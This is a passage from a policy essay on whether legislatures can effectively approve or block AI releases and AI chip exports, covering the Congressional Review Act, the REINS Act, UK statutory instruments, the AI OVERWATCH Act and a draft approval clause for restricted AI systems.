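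Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions, including 22 in 2025. The power has worked mainly when a new president wanted to undo a predecessor's rules. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* records another 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed, none of which overturned a rule. Joe Biden vetoed 11 of them in 2023 and 2024. This record gives little reason to think Congress could use disapproval to stop an AI release that the sitting president supported.

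Arms sales offer even stronger evidence. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the arms export law, none of which blocked a sale.

Some Republicans have long wanted to reverse the default that federal regulations take effect unless Congress blocks them. Their REINS Act, short for Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny, would prevent a major rule from taking effect unless Congress passed a joint resolution of approval, normally within 70 days on which the houses sit. A rule is generally major if its economic effect is at least $100 million a year. The House passed versions of the bill in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but none became law. In Florida, the legislature has had to ratify costly agency rules since 2010.

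Supporters of the REINS Act mostly want fewer regulations, and requiring Congress to approve new ones would help them because Congress so often fails to act. In an AI law, that inaction would restrain companies if their models needed approval, but it would protect them from regulation if safety rules needed approval. A drafter could easily weaken the regulator by mistake by copying the REINS procedure into an AI bill.

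British legislators reject regulations even less often. Ministers' regulations usually take the form of statutory instruments. In a 2016 lecture, the former Lord Chief Justice Igor Judge said that either House had rejected only 17 of 170,000 statutory instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation*. The House of Commons had not rejected any since 1979. These counts may miss a few early cases. When Earl Russell asked for similar figures in 2002, the government warned that officials had not collected them systematically until recently (Hansard's *HL Deb 06 March 2002 vol 632 cc23-5WA* (2002)).

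The number is low partly because opponents get little time. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, explains in *Living on a prayer (motion)* that members object under the negative procedure by proposing a "prayer", a motion to annul the regulations. But the government controls most of the Commons timetable. *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021) describes how MPs debated such motions on three successive days just before a session ended, which improved the government's record.

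The affirmative procedure guarantees a vote, but a government with a majority nearly always wins it. The Lords can reject regulations, and the Commons can't overrule the rejection. Peers rarely use this power because they are unelected. When they withheld approval of cuts to tax credits in 2015, the government threatened to limit their powers.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

A U.S. law may soon let Congress vote on AI chip exports. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), introduced in the House of Representatives by the Republican Brian Mast, would require a licence for each export of advanced AI chips to China, Russia and several other countries. At least 30 days before approving an application, the Commerce Department would have to send it to Congress, identify the buyer and the quantity, and explain how the licence conditions would keep the chips from the military of the buyer's country. The department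 could not issue the licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against the export within those 30 days.

The word "enacts" makes this power much weaker, because Congress would have to introduce and pass the resolution, send it to the president and, if necessary, override a veto, all within 30 days. The Constitution gives the president ten days to decide, not counting Sundays. If the president used all ten, Congress would have to pass the resolution within roughly 16 days to leave any time for an override. Congress could still pass an ordinary law later, but the chips might already have shipped.

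The original House bill at least provides a fast procedure. It uses Senate rules from a 1976 arms export law, which let senators force a resolution out of committee and limit debate to ten hours, so a filibuster can't stop it. In the House, the resolution gets priority only after a committee has reported it, so a committee chair who supported the sale could hold it there until the 30 days ran out.

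Later versions weakened or removed the vote.

| Version | Can Congress block a licence? | Fast procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House bill, December 2025 | Yes, by a joint resolution enacted within 30 days | In the Senate; in the House only after a committee reports |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No, it only receives notice and the department waits 30 days | Not applicable |
| Mast's text for the House defence bill, June 2026 | Yes, by a joint resolution enacted within 30 days | None |

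Mast's June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), also contains a drafting mistake. It extends the notice period to 60 days for applications that reach Congress between 10 July and 7 September, evidently because members are away for much of the summer, but it doesn't extend the deadline for the resolution. A resolution passed on day 40 would have no effect under the clause, even though the notice period for the sale would have 20 days left.

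The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would instead require the department to refuse every licence to these countries for the most powerful chips, and for many data centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. Mast's June text contains the same ban. After about two years, officials could change the technical limits without a vote, though they would have to consult Congress.

In July, Senator Jim Banks, the Senate sponsor, got his version into the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to attach the measure to the final defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the measure would ban sales of the best chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days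 to block licences for other chips. If so, the negotiators have kept the vote in the House version, and the vote's value will depend largely on whether they also restored the fast procedure. The defence bill is hard to veto because Congress passes one every year, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain.

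Critics make two main objections, the first of which is that the bill intrudes on the president's constitutional authority. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, answers that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and that courts have never struck down the similar procedure for arms sales. He seems to be right, because presidents control exports under powers that Congress gave them by statute.

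The second objection is that politics would make exports unpredictable. Mario Ottero of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argues in the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026) that a congressional veto would add gridlock and make the United States an unreliable supplier. About two-thirds of leading American chipmakers' revenue comes from abroad, and he says this revenue pays for their research. He prefers hearings and classified briefings. But Congress could block only sales to the listed adversaries, so most of that foreign revenue would be unaffected. Some American companies would also find it easier to install chips in friendly countries. If gridlock kept Congress from acting, the export licence could still go ahead.

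Khawam's own concern is more persuasive. He thinks that 30 days is too short to judge a complicated export, and that arms sales reviews work mainly because the State Department consults committees informally beforehand. If a senior member objects, the department usually waits. But the administration can ignore an objection, as it did in February 2025 over $8 billion in arms for Israel. An administration that opposed the chip law would have little reason to consult.

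### Deadlines, debate and amendments

Under an approval rule, a Speaker or Senate majority leader could stop a release by never scheduling the vote. An expedited procedure prevents this by setting a date for the vote, letting any member call up the resolution if a committee holds it back, and limiting debate. The limit on debate also prevents a filibuster, so stopping a release would take 51 senators instead of 41.

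The deadline should count only days on which Congress sits, as the Congressional Review Act does. That act gives members roughly 60 working days to use its fast procedure, and a new period in the next session if the current one ends too soon. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service estimated that members in 2026 could use the new period to challenge rules submitted as far back as August 2025. Counting only sitting days would make an AI company's wait less certain, particularly in an election year.

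No deadline for a vote is completely secure, because each house controls its own rules. In 2008 President Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia under a law that guaranteed a vote within 90 session days. The House voted to suspend the timetable, and Congress didn't approve the agreement until 2011.

Whether to allow amendments is a harder choice. If the law bans them, nobody can attach an unrelated tax cut to the approval of an AI system, and both houses will vote on the same text. But members who would accept a release with tighter security have to accept or reject the proposal as written. One solution is to let the agency withdraw a proposal before the vote and submit a stricter one.

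In Britain, a Hansard Society working group suggested a compromise in PoliticsHome (2024). MPs could propose changes to regulations by amending the motion to approve them, and the Lords could ask the government to "think again". Some Acts already contain enhanced affirmative procedures, which give Parliament more time and information before it votes. The House of Lords Constitution Committee complained in the UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process* that there are too many slightly different versions. It told the government to reuse one of them in future bills, which a British AI bill could easily do.

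### Emergencies and withdrawal of consent

In an emergency, an official can stop a system by suspending its licence immediately and explaining the decision later. Allowing an unapproved system is harder, but a government might need one urgently, for example to find and repair the software flaws exploited in a cyberattack on hospitals.

The arms export law lets the president skip congressional review by certifying an emergency. In 2019 the Trump administration used this power for sales to Saudi Arabia, and members of both parties threatened to abolish it. The REINS Act is stricter, because it would let a major rule take effect for only 90 days in an emergency. In Britain, some regulations similarly start at once but lapse unless Parliament approves them, usually within 28 or 40 days, according to w4mp's *Legislation*, a guide for parliamentary staff.

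A permission that lapses is the better model for AI. It should name the organisations that can use the system and never allow anyone to publish the weights.

Congress also needs a way to withdraw its consent. It can pass a new law, but the president could veto it, and *Chadha* prevents either house from acting alone. If the approval expires after a fixed period, the president can't keep it in force with a veto, and supporters of the system would have to win another vote to renew it.

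The agency should be able to suspend a licence in the meantime if new evidence warrants it. The statute should also state that approval is temporary, which would weaken any claim for compensation. A resolution that banned one company's product by name might face a different challenge, since the Constitution bars Congress from punishing anyone without a trial. The Russian company Kaspersky made this argument against a ban on its software in government systems, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the ban was a security measure, not a punishment.

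### Delay, deadlock and rubber stamps

Even a quick vote would take weeks, and the Yucca Mountain resolution took more than three months. Such delays would be a serious drawback if every new model had to wait for a vote. If Congress voted on classes of models instead, only the first developers to reach a new level of danger would have to wait, and they could apply before they began training. Later models in the class would need only an agency licence. Some delay would remain, but a few months is reasonable if the risk is severe enough to justify a vote.

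Deadlock is harder to avoid. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. That deadlock favoured the companies, because they could release models without anyone's consent. Under an approval rule, deadlock would favour opponents of a release. Some supporters of the rule would welcome this, but an unrelated quarrel could keep a valuable medical system off the market. A guaranteed vote at least separates a decision to refuse from a failure to decide, which matters because Congress can't justify a ban to the public as its own considered choice if it never votes.

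The opposite worry is that legislators would approve everything. The British Parliament's record on regulations seems to support this, although most regulations are routine and ministers sometimes drop a proposal when they expect to lose. Members are more likely to take a vote seriously if such votes are rare, if an independent body has published its evidence beforehand, and if each member's vote is on record. A vote on a package of 20 systems would almost certainly get less attention than a vote on one new ability. These measures wouldn't help much against strong party discipline, which is a bigger problem in Britain than in the United States.

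### A model clause and where it could fail

A short American clause might read as follows.

> (1) No person may train, use or release an AI system in a restricted class unless a joint resolution approving that act for that class is in force and the Agency has licensed the system.
>
> (2) A system belongs to a restricted class if it meets the capability test for that class in Schedule 1, or if its developer expects or ought to expect it to.
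>
> (3) Within 180 days of a developer's request, the Agency must publish its evidence on the class and recommend which acts, if any, Congress should allow, on what conditions, and for how long, up to two years.
>
> (4) The majority leader of each house must then introduce a joint resolution that expressly approves the recommended terms and contains nothing else. After 20 session days, any member may call it up, even if a committee still holds it. Each house must vote within 30 session days, after at most ten hours of debate and without amendment.
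>
> (5) If Congress does not enact the resolution, or once the approval expires, subsection (1) applies in full.
>
> (6) In an emergency, the President may let named public bodies use a system for up to 30 days, and must send Congress the reasons the same day. The President may not renew this permission or allow anyone to publish the system's weights.
>
> (7) The Agency may suspend a licence at once on new evidence of serious danger.

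The word "expressly" in subsection (4) does the same work as the express-termination clause in S. 4214.

The test in Schedule 1 would probably fail first, because developers would learn to stay just below it and only Congress could change it. The clause could let the Agency add to the test immediately but require a joint resolution to relax it. That would give the Agency much power over what needs approval, so Congress might want the Agency's additions to lapse after a year unless Congress confirmed them.

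Subsection (3) also lets the Agency prevent a vote, because Congress has no terms to approve if the Agency recommends allowing nothing. An agency that served the president could use this to protect a ban or a favoured company's position. The law could reduce that risk by letting a fixed number of members, say 100 in the House or 20 in the Senate, force a vote on terms they propose.

The two-year limit on approval could become a formality once people depended on a system. If hospitals and banks used it every day, few legislators would vote to switch it off, whatever the evidence. The clause would work better if an expired approval first blocked new models and new customers, and gave existing users another six months to find a replacement.

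Finally, a later Congress could approve a class in one sentence of a thousand-page defence bill, without the Agency's report or a separate vote. The AI OVERWATCH Act is moving through Congress as part of the defence bill. No clause can prevent such an approval, because one Congress cannot bind a later one, and the same limit applies to the conditions in S. 4214.
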